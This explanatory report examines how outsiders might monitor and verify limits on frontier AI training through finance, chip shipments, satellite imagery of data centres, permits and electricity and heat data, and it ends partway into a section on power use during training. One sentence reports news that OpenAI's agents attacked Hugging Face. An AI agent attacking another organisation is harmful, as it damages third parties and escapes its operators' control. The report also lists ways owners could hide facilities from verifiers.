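# Observing power, chips and capital to monitor and verify limits on AI training

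## Limits on AI training and what can be seen from outside

Developers train the most capable AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town. Resources on that scale are expensive and hard to hide, so researchers have proposed using them to check compliance with limits on training, such as a cap on the size of a training run or an agreement to pause large runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives three reasons why computing power suits this purpose: frontier training requires it, outsiders can detect and count the hardware, and few firms make or own that hardware. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of a model, are easy to copy and much harder to observe.

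Outsiders can learn a good deal about how much computing capacity a company has, even when they cannot tell what it is doing with that capacity on a given day. Much of the difficulty in checking a limit on training, or a claim by a company or state that it has stopped its large training runs, comes from this gap. In a small example from November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the company had put off the start of its next large run by at least six weeks. The forum user StanislavKrym reproduced the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, fairly objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the day the run began.

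### Training, inference and the units of computing

Training is the process that produces a model. A program repeatedly feeds the model text, images or practice problems, scores the model's output, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (the weights). Pretraining, the stage that Anthropic postponed, gives a model its basic abilities and is the longest and most expensive part of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

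Today's leading chips can both train AI models and run them (inference). In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday describes a proposal to stop making "training-capable" chips, the kind Nvidia sells, and make inference-only chips instead. His example of a building full of training-capable chips is the Stargate site in Texas, where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model. Such a site can train models one month and serve customers the next without anyone moving a server.

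The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a run falls under a limit. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure is out of date because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, a pace that multiplies it by sixteen in two years.

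Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert their capacity to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A set of chips has a capacity of one H100e if its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, equals that of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at peak and draws up to 700 watts.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that gets a third of the peak speed out of each chip lasts about seventeen days on 10,000 H100s, and the chips alone draw 7 megawatts. On 1,000 H100s, the same run lasts nearly six months and the chips draw 0.7 megawatts, about as much as a large supermarket might use. A compute threshold therefore does not determine the size of the building that an inspector has to find, unless the limit also covers time or the number of chips in one place.

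### The calls for pacing in 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4. In 2026 similar calls came from inside the industry. In July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to a summary by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. News then spread that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. It proposed resident outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments, but not a halt to training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Later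 that month the US and China issued near-identical statements announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. A further meeting was due in Miami in mid-December. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which asked for federal legislation.

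So the two governments have no agreed limit on training to verify. The proposals also differ in how much of them an outsider could check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of training. Larger training runs need more chips and power, which an outsider could look for. Amodei's second essay considers a cap on the computing that companies devote to new capabilities, but he prefers a rule that forbids training or deploying models past a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as UA.News summarises it. Satellite images cannot show whether a company is following that rule. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a version of pacing in which companies that cross a danger threshold would move resources from the riskiest research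 to safer work. Satellite images would not show that shift either, since it could take place entirely inside one building, with the same chips running at the same power.

### From money to a training run

A large training run comes at the end of a sequence that can take years, and each step leaves its own trace.

Before a data centre is built, a company approves the spending, borrows money, or signs a long lease with a firm that will build it. These decisions leave traces in accounts, loan documents and stock-exchange filings, and in bank records that usually only governments can obtain. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and could compare the results with customs data. Public records may appear months after the commitment, since listed companies publish accounts at intervals and private ones may publish very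 little. A budget for data centres also does not show how much of the capacity will be used for training.

Two kinds of work then proceed side by side: the buyer orders chips, and a builder prepares somewhere to put them.

Chips leave a trail of orders, factory output, shipments and customs declarations. Wasil and colleagues would count it as a sign of a violation if a region imported far more high-performance chips than its declared data centres needed. But a region's imports don't include chips that its customers rent abroad. In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced restrictions that, AsiaOne reports, also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

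Observers can detect a data centre from planning files, applications for a grid connection and cleared ground, and later from its cooling plant and substation. Commercial satellites can resolve details less than a metre across, enough to identify specialised cooling units. Construction takes far longer than installing servers, so observers will usually see the building well before the chips are in it.

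The electrical load appears last, because the site draws little power and gives off little heat until technicians install the chips and switch them on. After that, grid data and infrared images become useful, and an analyst who can measure the energy reaching the site can roughly estimate the computing done there. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The training run itself starts at some point after the load appears.

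Observers learn the least about training from the traces that give the most warning. By the time the traces most closely tied to training appear, a run may already be under way.

Outsiders can check a promise not to build data centres much more easily than a promise not to train models. A company that stops training still has its loans, chips and building, and it has a strong reason to use the chips for inference, because idle chips earn nothing. Its electricity use may therefore barely change. Wasil and colleagues distinguish data centres that break an agreement from forbidden training runs inside known data centres. An illicit data centre leaves traces at every step from the loan onwards, while an illicit run in a known one may leave a trace only in the data centre's pattern of power use, if at all.

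### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means gathering evidence about computing resources and their use, with or without the owner's consent. Verification means satisfying another party that a commitment is being kept. An analyst who counts cooling units in a satellite image is monitoring. The count verifies a commitment only if it is relevant to what the parties promised and the doubting party accepts it as sufficient evidence.

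Published definitions of verification differ. Wasil and colleagues define it as the ability to detect non-compliance, ideally with high probability and before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. They assume an opponent who is trying to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party", and wants this done without exposing the developer's secrets. That wording leaves more room for an honest developer to provide evidence of its own compliance. The difference matters a great deal for a pause, because an outsider who finds no training can't distinguish compliance from successful concealment without a method that has a known chance of detecting violations.

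Methods also differ in whose cooperation they need. National technical means are a state's own methods of observation, such as satellites and intercepted signals, which need no access to the site. Wasil and colleagues include five methods in this group: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs analysis, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. A second group, visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers, needs the inspected country's consent. A third needs the cooperation of hardware manufacturers, who would build chips that report their location or use.

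Private observers have only some of the tools in the first group. A journalist or researcher can buy satellite images and read accounts and permits, but cannot intercept communications or order a bank to hand over records. Developers can fill part of the gap by granting access. Anthropic, for example, agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Access is harder to obtain between rival states, because data on the location and capacity of computing sites can reveal strategic secrets.

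Hardware might reduce the need for trust, but experts disagree widely about when, or whether, it could. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for verification built into chips that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Methods that need no permission are available now, which is the main reason to find out what they can detect.

### Five questions to ask of any signal

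Five questions make it possible to compare signals as different as a bond prospectus and a warm roof.

1. How small a facility does it show? Every method has a detection floor, the size of facility below which it can no longer be relied on to find one. In the example above, the slow run needed less than a megawatt for its chips. A method that works only above 100 megawatts would miss it, and would miss the seventeen-day run too. An owner can also divide a large project among several sites, each below the floor.

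2. How early does it appear? The date to measure against is the day on which a run would cross the threshold. A building site may give more than a year's warning. A rise in electrical load might come a few weeks before the limit is passed, or after it if the analysis is slow.

3. Does it identify the owner? A satellite image shows a roof and leaves the name to other records. A customs form names a consignee, who may be a reseller. Even a firm answer may name the wrong party, because the company that owns a data centre is often not the one that trains models in it, and a promise by an AI developer binds the tenant.

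4. Does it separate training from other work? Money, chips and buildings do so weakly at best, since all of them serve inference as well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board does count the division of computing between training and inference among the things that verifiers could check now or soon, but the means it lists are audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware mechanisms and protected insiders. All of these depend on access or on someone inside.

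5. How easily can the owner falsify it? Wasil and colleagues give an evasion for each of their five national technical means. A buyer can purchase through shell companies, use older or home-made chips, put the data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant where its consumption is hard to distinguish. Some of these cost far more than others. A shell company is paperwork, while an underground hall with hidden cooling is a major engineering project that may leave traces of its own. The authors' remedy is to combine methods so that the strengths of one cover the holes in another. That works to the extent that the holes are in different places: a single shell company can mislead the bank and the customs office at once, but it does nothing to cool the roof.

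## Finding data centres and estimating their size from images and permits

Buildings are probably the evidence that private observers can track best, because anyone can buy satellite images and American local governments put many permits online. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses both to keep an open database of large AI data centres. By the end of November 2026, the database covered 99 sites, whose combined IT power Epoch estimated at 15.7 gigawatts. IT power is the electricity that a site's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch treats buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are within roughly 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not they are networked together.

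### Finding a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists where its analysts usually get their first lead on a data centre: company announcements, news reports, social media, other organisations' databases and Epoch's own earlier list of computing clusters. The New York Times, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, and they read that some of these were in Madison County. They noticed a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county and zoomed in on the buildings there. They confirmed the find by comparing it with an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. A search for one site sometimes turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, the analysts also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

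Data centres are much easier to find in images when a lead narrows the search to one county. In the Federation of American Scientists' guide to image analysis, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst who also contributed to Epoch's database doubts that anyone can reliably find data centres from images without knowing where to look, since the buildings may be too generic. Automated searches remain mostly an idea, because they would need many training images and a model that can tell data centres from other industrial plants. The method therefore depends heavily on someone having already mentioned the site, and an owner who announces nothing and stays out of the news removes most of the leads.

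Once the analysts have a candidate site, they look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. A factory can have any one of these, but Epoch AI considers the combination distinctive of data centres.

Cooling equipment is the most informative feature visible in images. AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment that removes it usually extends outside the building, onto the roof or along the walls. Cooling towers, which release heat to the air from a water-cooled system, appear as rectangular blocks with large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers blow air over coils filled with refrigerant and have many smaller fans. The chillers at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each.

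Backup generators, usually diesel, are narrow boxes without fans that stand in regular rows beside the hall. The substation links the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables in view. Warehouses have a similar footprint, but the Federation of American Scientists says they can be told apart because they have only lorries and loading bays around the edges.

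Images with 50-centimetre pixels show most of these features, but counting the fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Clouds can delay an observation. A substation next to a data hall may supply a different customer.

### Dating the construction

Coarser images are good enough to follow a site over time. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-metre pixels, which show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives a typical sequence for a Google site in Nebraska. Land clearing began in November 2021. The first building was operating by April 2024, which Epoch inferred because the roof had been finished for six months and the surrounding equipment for five. Builders started the roof of the third building in March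 2025, two of its cooling towers had fans by October, and Epoch estimates that it opened at the end of June 2026. Anyone watching the roof alone would have had about fifteen months' notice of that opening.

Epoch also lists a fourth Omaha building for January 2028 and a fifth for that July. These dates are much weaker evidence because both plots were still empty in May 2026. Epoch expects the buildings because there is enough cleared land for them, and it estimates their construction time from that of the third.

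Images are most useful when they contradict a company's claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from earlier that month, which showed unfinished foundations. In August, some of the main building still had no steel. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the guide acknowledges, but it clearly could not meet its first target of opening by the third quarter of 2025, and it had meanwhile moved completion of an initial phase to December 2026. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show, from the foundations, how many rows of racks the builders plan to install.

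### What permits add

Permits can reveal what an owner intends to build, sometimes before there is anything to photograph. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The permit lists at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often size the generators to carry the site's peak load, so their total capacity gives a rough estimate of that load. Applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Other legal documents sometimes help, such as the tax abatement agreement that Epoch AI found for the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data centre.

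Generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to load at the largest sites. At Abilene, Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* identified ten gas turbines, which Crusoe describes as backup for the data halls in place of diesel generators. At the manufacturer's rating of 36.8 megawatts each, they could supply 368 megawatts. Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power at 824 megawatts, so an analyst who estimated the site's power from the turbines alone would get less than half that figure.

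Plans also change. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* cites OpenAI's withdrawal from an expansion at Abilene as proof that a project can change after construction begins. A permit is therefore good evidence of a developer's intentions but not of what has been built.

Owners can also exceed their permits. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines. By July it had approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Outsiders checked a numerical limit, found a breach and later confirmed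 that it had ended, which is roughly what a verifier of an AI agreement would hope to do. But anyone could count the turbines because they were large and stood outdoors, while a limit on training applies to work done indoors.

### From fans to megawatts

To estimate how much power a building can use, Epoch works backwards from the heat it can get rid of. The analysts collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. They then calculate

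IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The division is necessary because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the power of the whole facility by multiplying IT power by peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power to IT power at full capacity. Unless there is evidence for another figure, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

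One of Google's Omaha buildings, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30 megawatts per tower, or 210.5 megawatts in total. A permit document lists the towers' nominal flow as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons per minute to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1 per cent of the estimate from the image.

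That is impressive, but it confirms only the cooling capacity. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a building with 210.5 megawatts of cooling should have between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power. The Epoch AI entry for Omaha lists only 79 megawatts for each building, and neither the entry nor the methodology explains the gap. Spare towers might account for some of it. Whatever the reason, an analyst can measure the cooling equipment almost perfectly and still be unsure of the electrical load by a factor of two or more.

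### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true capacity, the estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it compared the model's results with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value.

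This range probably understates the model's error. The largest error was higher before Epoch tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A further analysis gives a more cautious figure, suggesting that 80 per cent of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true figure then probably lies between 71 and 140. Under an agreement that limited the power of a site, inspectors could use such an estimate to spot a site with three times its allowance, but not to prove that a site had exceeded its limit by 20 per cent.

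The model also depends on the analyst identifying the equipment correctly. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts caught the mistake because this was far too much for a building of that size, but they might well have believed an estimate that was only 50 per cent too high.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch has six estimates of each building's total facility power, some from direct reports and some from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch judged 147 the most trustworthy. The highest estimate is only 37 per cent above the lowest, which is close agreement for such different kinds of evidence. The estimates agree partly because Crusoe, the builder, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in a company report, which a developer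 trying to conceal a project would be unlikely to do.

### How much of the world's capacity the database covers

Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covered 45 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 78 per cent. It gets the world total from its database of chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 per cent in September, when the data centre database had 86 sites.

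A much lower figure, about 15 per cent of AI chips, was still being cited in July 2026. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced the database that November. The database then covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million H100e out of roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. The figure was reasonable at the time, but the database has since grown to cover several times as many sites.

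The 45 per cent is not a detection rate, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and has only recently expanded beyond the United States. Some of the missing capacity is at sites its analysts have not looked for, and some may be at sites they could not find. A verifier would need to know how much is at sites they could not find, but the estimate does not separate the two.

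### Reading a site in China

Outside the United States, the rules on publishing permits vary widely and analysts have fewer documents to work with. They can still learn a lot, as they have about Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus of three zones on land where villages once stood. Company documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives dates for the buildings and reports that only two of the zones have the dense cooling typical of AI work.

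| Date in operation | Main evidence | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1: structure complete, fans turning | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4: structure complete, fans turning, cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5: structure complete, fans turning | 170 MW |
| 22 December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2: official notice of completion in September, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW |
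| 17 February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6: under construction, date based on the pace of earlier buildings | 351 MW |

Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. In March 2026 the analysts also saw what looked like water vapour above some of Building 1's towers. They saw none above Building 4, where a crane was still at work, so they did not yet count it as fully operational. Such signs, like the thermal images that Epoch sometimes gets from drones, help to show whether a finished building is operating.

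Cottier and Bye put the campus's IT capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on Epoch's study, attributes this to four buildings, three of them operating, and mentions two cross-checks: a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. The figures agree about as well as those for Abilene. Epoch then multiplies the capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger district, which gives roughly the 216 megawatts in the table. Satellite images could not have provided this correction, and it applies a district average to a single campus.

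Local officials and Huawei also supplied some of the evidence. Work at Horinger began with an official ceremony, a local government published the notice on Building 2, and the forecast for Building 6 relies on reports that it can hold 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of IT power, using satellite images, the cooling model and data on available chips, but no permits or company disclosures on capacity. The entry names ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, only as the possible owner and user of the chips. An outsider can therefore estimate the size of a large, openly built data centre in China and date its construction, but its future and its users are harder to establish. Neither case tests whether Epoch could find a site that the Chinese government wanted to hide.

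### What the method misses

The first gap is small data centres. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity, and smaller sites attract less news and leave a smaller footprint. The Federation of American Scientists likewise limits its guide to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial or city buildings and may lack the usual outdoor equipment. This is a serious problem for a cap on training compute, since even the seventeen-day run in the earlier example would fit in a far smaller site.

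The capacity of some large data centres is also hard to estimate from images. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, uses a standard design with no obvious fans outside, yet one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model does not cover this design, so its analysts need other evidence of capacity. They expect the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building. Even if it does, an owner who wanted to avoid attention could accept some inefficiency and keep using it.

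Even a perfect estimate of a data centre's capacity may not show who uses it, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic often keep secret which rented data centres they use and how much of each. At Omaha, the owner is certain and the construction record goes back to 2021, but Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user only with the label "speculative".

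## Telling whether a site is running from heat and electricity data

A data centre can look finished from above months before it starts operating. In March 2026 all eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had roofs, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed four of them as not yet confirmed operational because builders were still fitting them out. Epoch credited the site with 421 megawatts of IT power at the time and now counts 824, so an observer who went by the roofs alone would have thought the site about twice as powerful as it was.

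Spinning fans and water vapour in ordinary images are one sign that a building has started operating. Heat and electricity use are more direct evidence, because chips cannot compute without drawing power.

### What a thermal sensor measures

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A site that draws 100 megawatts gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, so an observer who could measure that heat would know the site's power use about as well as someone reading its electricity meter.

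Thermal infrared sensors measure the radiation coming off surfaces, so analysts must convert the readings into temperatures. *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026) describes the usual conversion. The analyst first turns the readings into radiance at the top of the atmosphere, then into a brightness temperature (the temperature at which a perfect emitter would radiate that much), and finally into surface temperature. The last step corrects for the air between the surface and the sensor and for how readily the surface radiates. Bare metal radiates poorly, so it can look much colder than it is.

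Errors in these corrections affect absolute temperatures more than the pattern of hot and cool areas. *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of heat in cities, compared its results for Detroit with an image from Landsat, a US government satellite program. The pattern matched well but the absolute temperatures did not, possibly because the satellite data lacked corrections. An analyst can therefore trust the temperature difference between two buildings in one image more than either building's absolute temperature.

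Even a perfect surface temperature reading does not measure how much heat a site gives off. Two sites with equal loads can look quite different in infrared, depending on how they are cooled. A cooling tower sheds most of its heat by evaporating water, so its surfaces may stay fairly cool, while an air-cooled chiller with the same capacity blows hot air past hot metal. Wind also carries heat away, and cloud blocks the infrared signal altogether.

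The time of day matters too, because full sun delivers about a kilowatt to each square metre. A four-hectare roof can therefore receive 40 megawatts, roughly the IT power of the first building at Huawei's Horinger site. Images taken at night avoid most of this heating. The seasons also change how much power a site uses for the same computing. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, where cooling took more power in summer and briefly exceeded the planned level. But Meta had planned to use only about a tenth of the site's power for cooling, so the effect on the total was probably modest.

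### Satellites and drones

| Instrument | Thermal pixel | Frequency of images | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 100 m | Every 16 days for each satellite | Free |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | About 70 m | Every few days, at varying hours | Free |
| SatVu's HotSat satellites | 3.5 m | To order | Commercial |
| Drones | Usually under 1 m | To order | Someone must fly one nearby |

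Landsat's thermal files come with 30-metre pixels, but software interpolates these from coarser measurements that each cover a hectare. If a row of chillers fills a tenth of that hectare and is 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings, the measured temperature rises by only about 1 degree. An analyst could easily mistake that for a difference in roofing, though comparing many images from before and after the start date might reveal the warming. The free satellites are therefore better for checking whether a large campus has warmed since it opened than for identifying which of its buildings are running. ECOSTRESS has the advantage of sometimes passing at night, whereas Landsat normally passes in the morning.

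About 800 of the commercial pixels fit into one Landsat pixel. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across, like those at Google's Omaha site, covers the area of two commercial pixels. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that one image, covering 16 square kilometres, can show whether the whole of a facility is live or just one part.

SatVu's best-known example is weaker than it looks. In December 2025 the company released a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and described it as showing near-real-time activity (SatVu, 2025). The site mines bitcoin and does not train AI. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the image probably dates from 2023, since the satellite failed in December 2023. The company then had no replacement in orbit for at least two years.

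Its successor, HotSat-2, has since produced more useful demonstrations. ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia* reports that the satellite recorded activity at a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced that refining had resumed there. SatVu's *Hot or Not* describes images of a US gas export plant on two dates, with different turbines running on each. Both cases support the claim that thermal images can show whether heavy equipment is on, but the evidence comes from the company that sells the images, and refineries and turbines run much hotter than chillers.

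At least one AI site has had a thermal survey. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a bulletin for paying clients, reported that drone images confirmed units 1 and 2 at Abilene were operational. Epoch AI also has thermal drone images of some sites, but does not calculate megawatts from them. Testing whether heat alone can yield a figure in megawatts would require comparing thermal readings with a data centre's own meter over different seasons and loads, which none of these demonstrations did.

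Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising for concealed data centres, because the heat from so many chips is hard to hide. That is plausible, but in each of these cases the observers already knew where to point the sensor.

### Requests for grid power

Electricity records for a site begin before construction. In the United States, a developer that wants grid power applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. Regional grid operators collect these requests for their own planning. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, tracks large loads that want to connect. PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states, accounts for the large loads its utilities expect when it forecasts demand. (PJM's better-known interconnection queue is a list of power plants.) The published figures are mostly totals by area and year, so an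 analyst can use them to decide where to look, but seldom to identify the company behind a planned site.

Applications for grid connections also overstate what developers will build. A developer can apply to several utilities for a single project and keep whichever offers power soonest, or apply in the hope of selling the site once it has a connection. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's grid, has gathered forecasts from the industry. They suggest that demand from large loads, mostly data centres, could grow by as much as 300 gigawatts between 2028 and 2030, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. NERC's own review covered about 33 gigawatts of data centres already operating. Total US generating capacity grew by only 41 gigawatts in 2024, according to figures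 cited by Ardestani and colleagues. Unless construction speeds up several times over, much of the 300 gigawatts will come late or not at all.

A request for power, like a permit, shows only an intention, while a contract is a firmer commitment. When a utility asks its state regulator to approve a special tariff or a new transmission line, the filing may give the size of the load and its start date. But utilities often black out the customer's name and terms as trade secrets, and the customer may be a subsidiary with a name that doesn't identify the parent company.

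### Electricity use after the site opens

The utility's meter records how much power a site draws, but the utility normally keeps each customer's readings confidential. A government can order a domestic utility to hand them over. To get readings from a rival's territory, it would need cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, espionage.

The public can see electricity demand only for whole regions. The US Energy Information Administration publishes hourly figures for each balancing area, a region in which one operator matches supply to demand, and ERCOT and PJM publish hourly figures for their own zones. A new 100-megawatt site would be hard to spot in a large region, where a hot afternoon can add thousands of megawatts. A very large site in a small region is easier to spot. SAN reports that in May 2026 a campus in Utah won approval for a planned 9 gigawatts, more than twice what the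 state typically needs. Opening a tenth of that would add more than a fifth to the state's usual demand, and anyone following the hourly figures would probably notice. Economists have similarly questioned China's reported growth by comparing it with the country's energy consumption.

Grid faults sometimes provide an accidental measurement of how much power data centres are using. When the voltage dips, data centres may switch to their backup supplies within moments of one another, and the grid operator sees the load vanish. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres shed 3 gigawatts from PJM's grid within seconds in 2026. *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (CIGRE US National Committee, 2025) lists earlier events, including two losses of about 1,500 megawatts on the network of Dominion, the utility serving northern Virginia's data centres, and the tripping of two single sites of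 68 and 80 megawatts elsewhere. The lost load must have been running just before the fault, so each event gives a minimum for the area. Because this method depends on a fault occurring, it can't be relied on for a reading on a particular day.

Even grid operators have limited knowledge of these customers. NERC found that planning models could not predict how 77 per cent of the data-centre load it reviewed would behave in a disturbance. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year and to propose criteria for registering their owners directly (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center*). Draft standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC and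 PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). If FERC approves direct registration, American regulators will have an official list of large computing sites, compiled for reasons unrelated to AI policy, though private observers may never see most of it.

### Power made on site

Grid records leave out the power a site generates for itself. Epoch AI reports that Abilene runs on a mix of grid power and gas burned on site, so someone with the utility's meter readings would underestimate its load by however much power the turbines were generating at the time. A site with no grid connection would not appear in these records.

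Gas turbines, like diesel generators, need an air-quality permit in the United States. At an efficiency of 40 per cent, the turbines at Abilene would burn about 2 million cubic metres of gas a day at their full output of 368 megawatts, so in practice they need a pipeline. American pipelines that cross state lines must post every day the volumes they schedule at each delivery point, which sometimes lets an analyst follow a plant's consumption, but pipelines that stay within Texas do not have to post these volumes.

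Turbines also make a site easier to see in the infrared. At the same efficiency, the Abilene turbines would give off about 550 megawatts of waste heat, much of it from a few exhaust stacks far hotter than any chiller. An owner who leaves the grid to avoid attention therefore gets rid of a meter whose readings were confidential anyway, and adds hot exhaust that satellites can detect. However, the permit gives only the maximum, and a thermal image shows the site only at the moment the satellite passes.

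### Why training makes power use swing

None of these records separates training from inference. The best hope of doing so lies in how power use changes from second to second.

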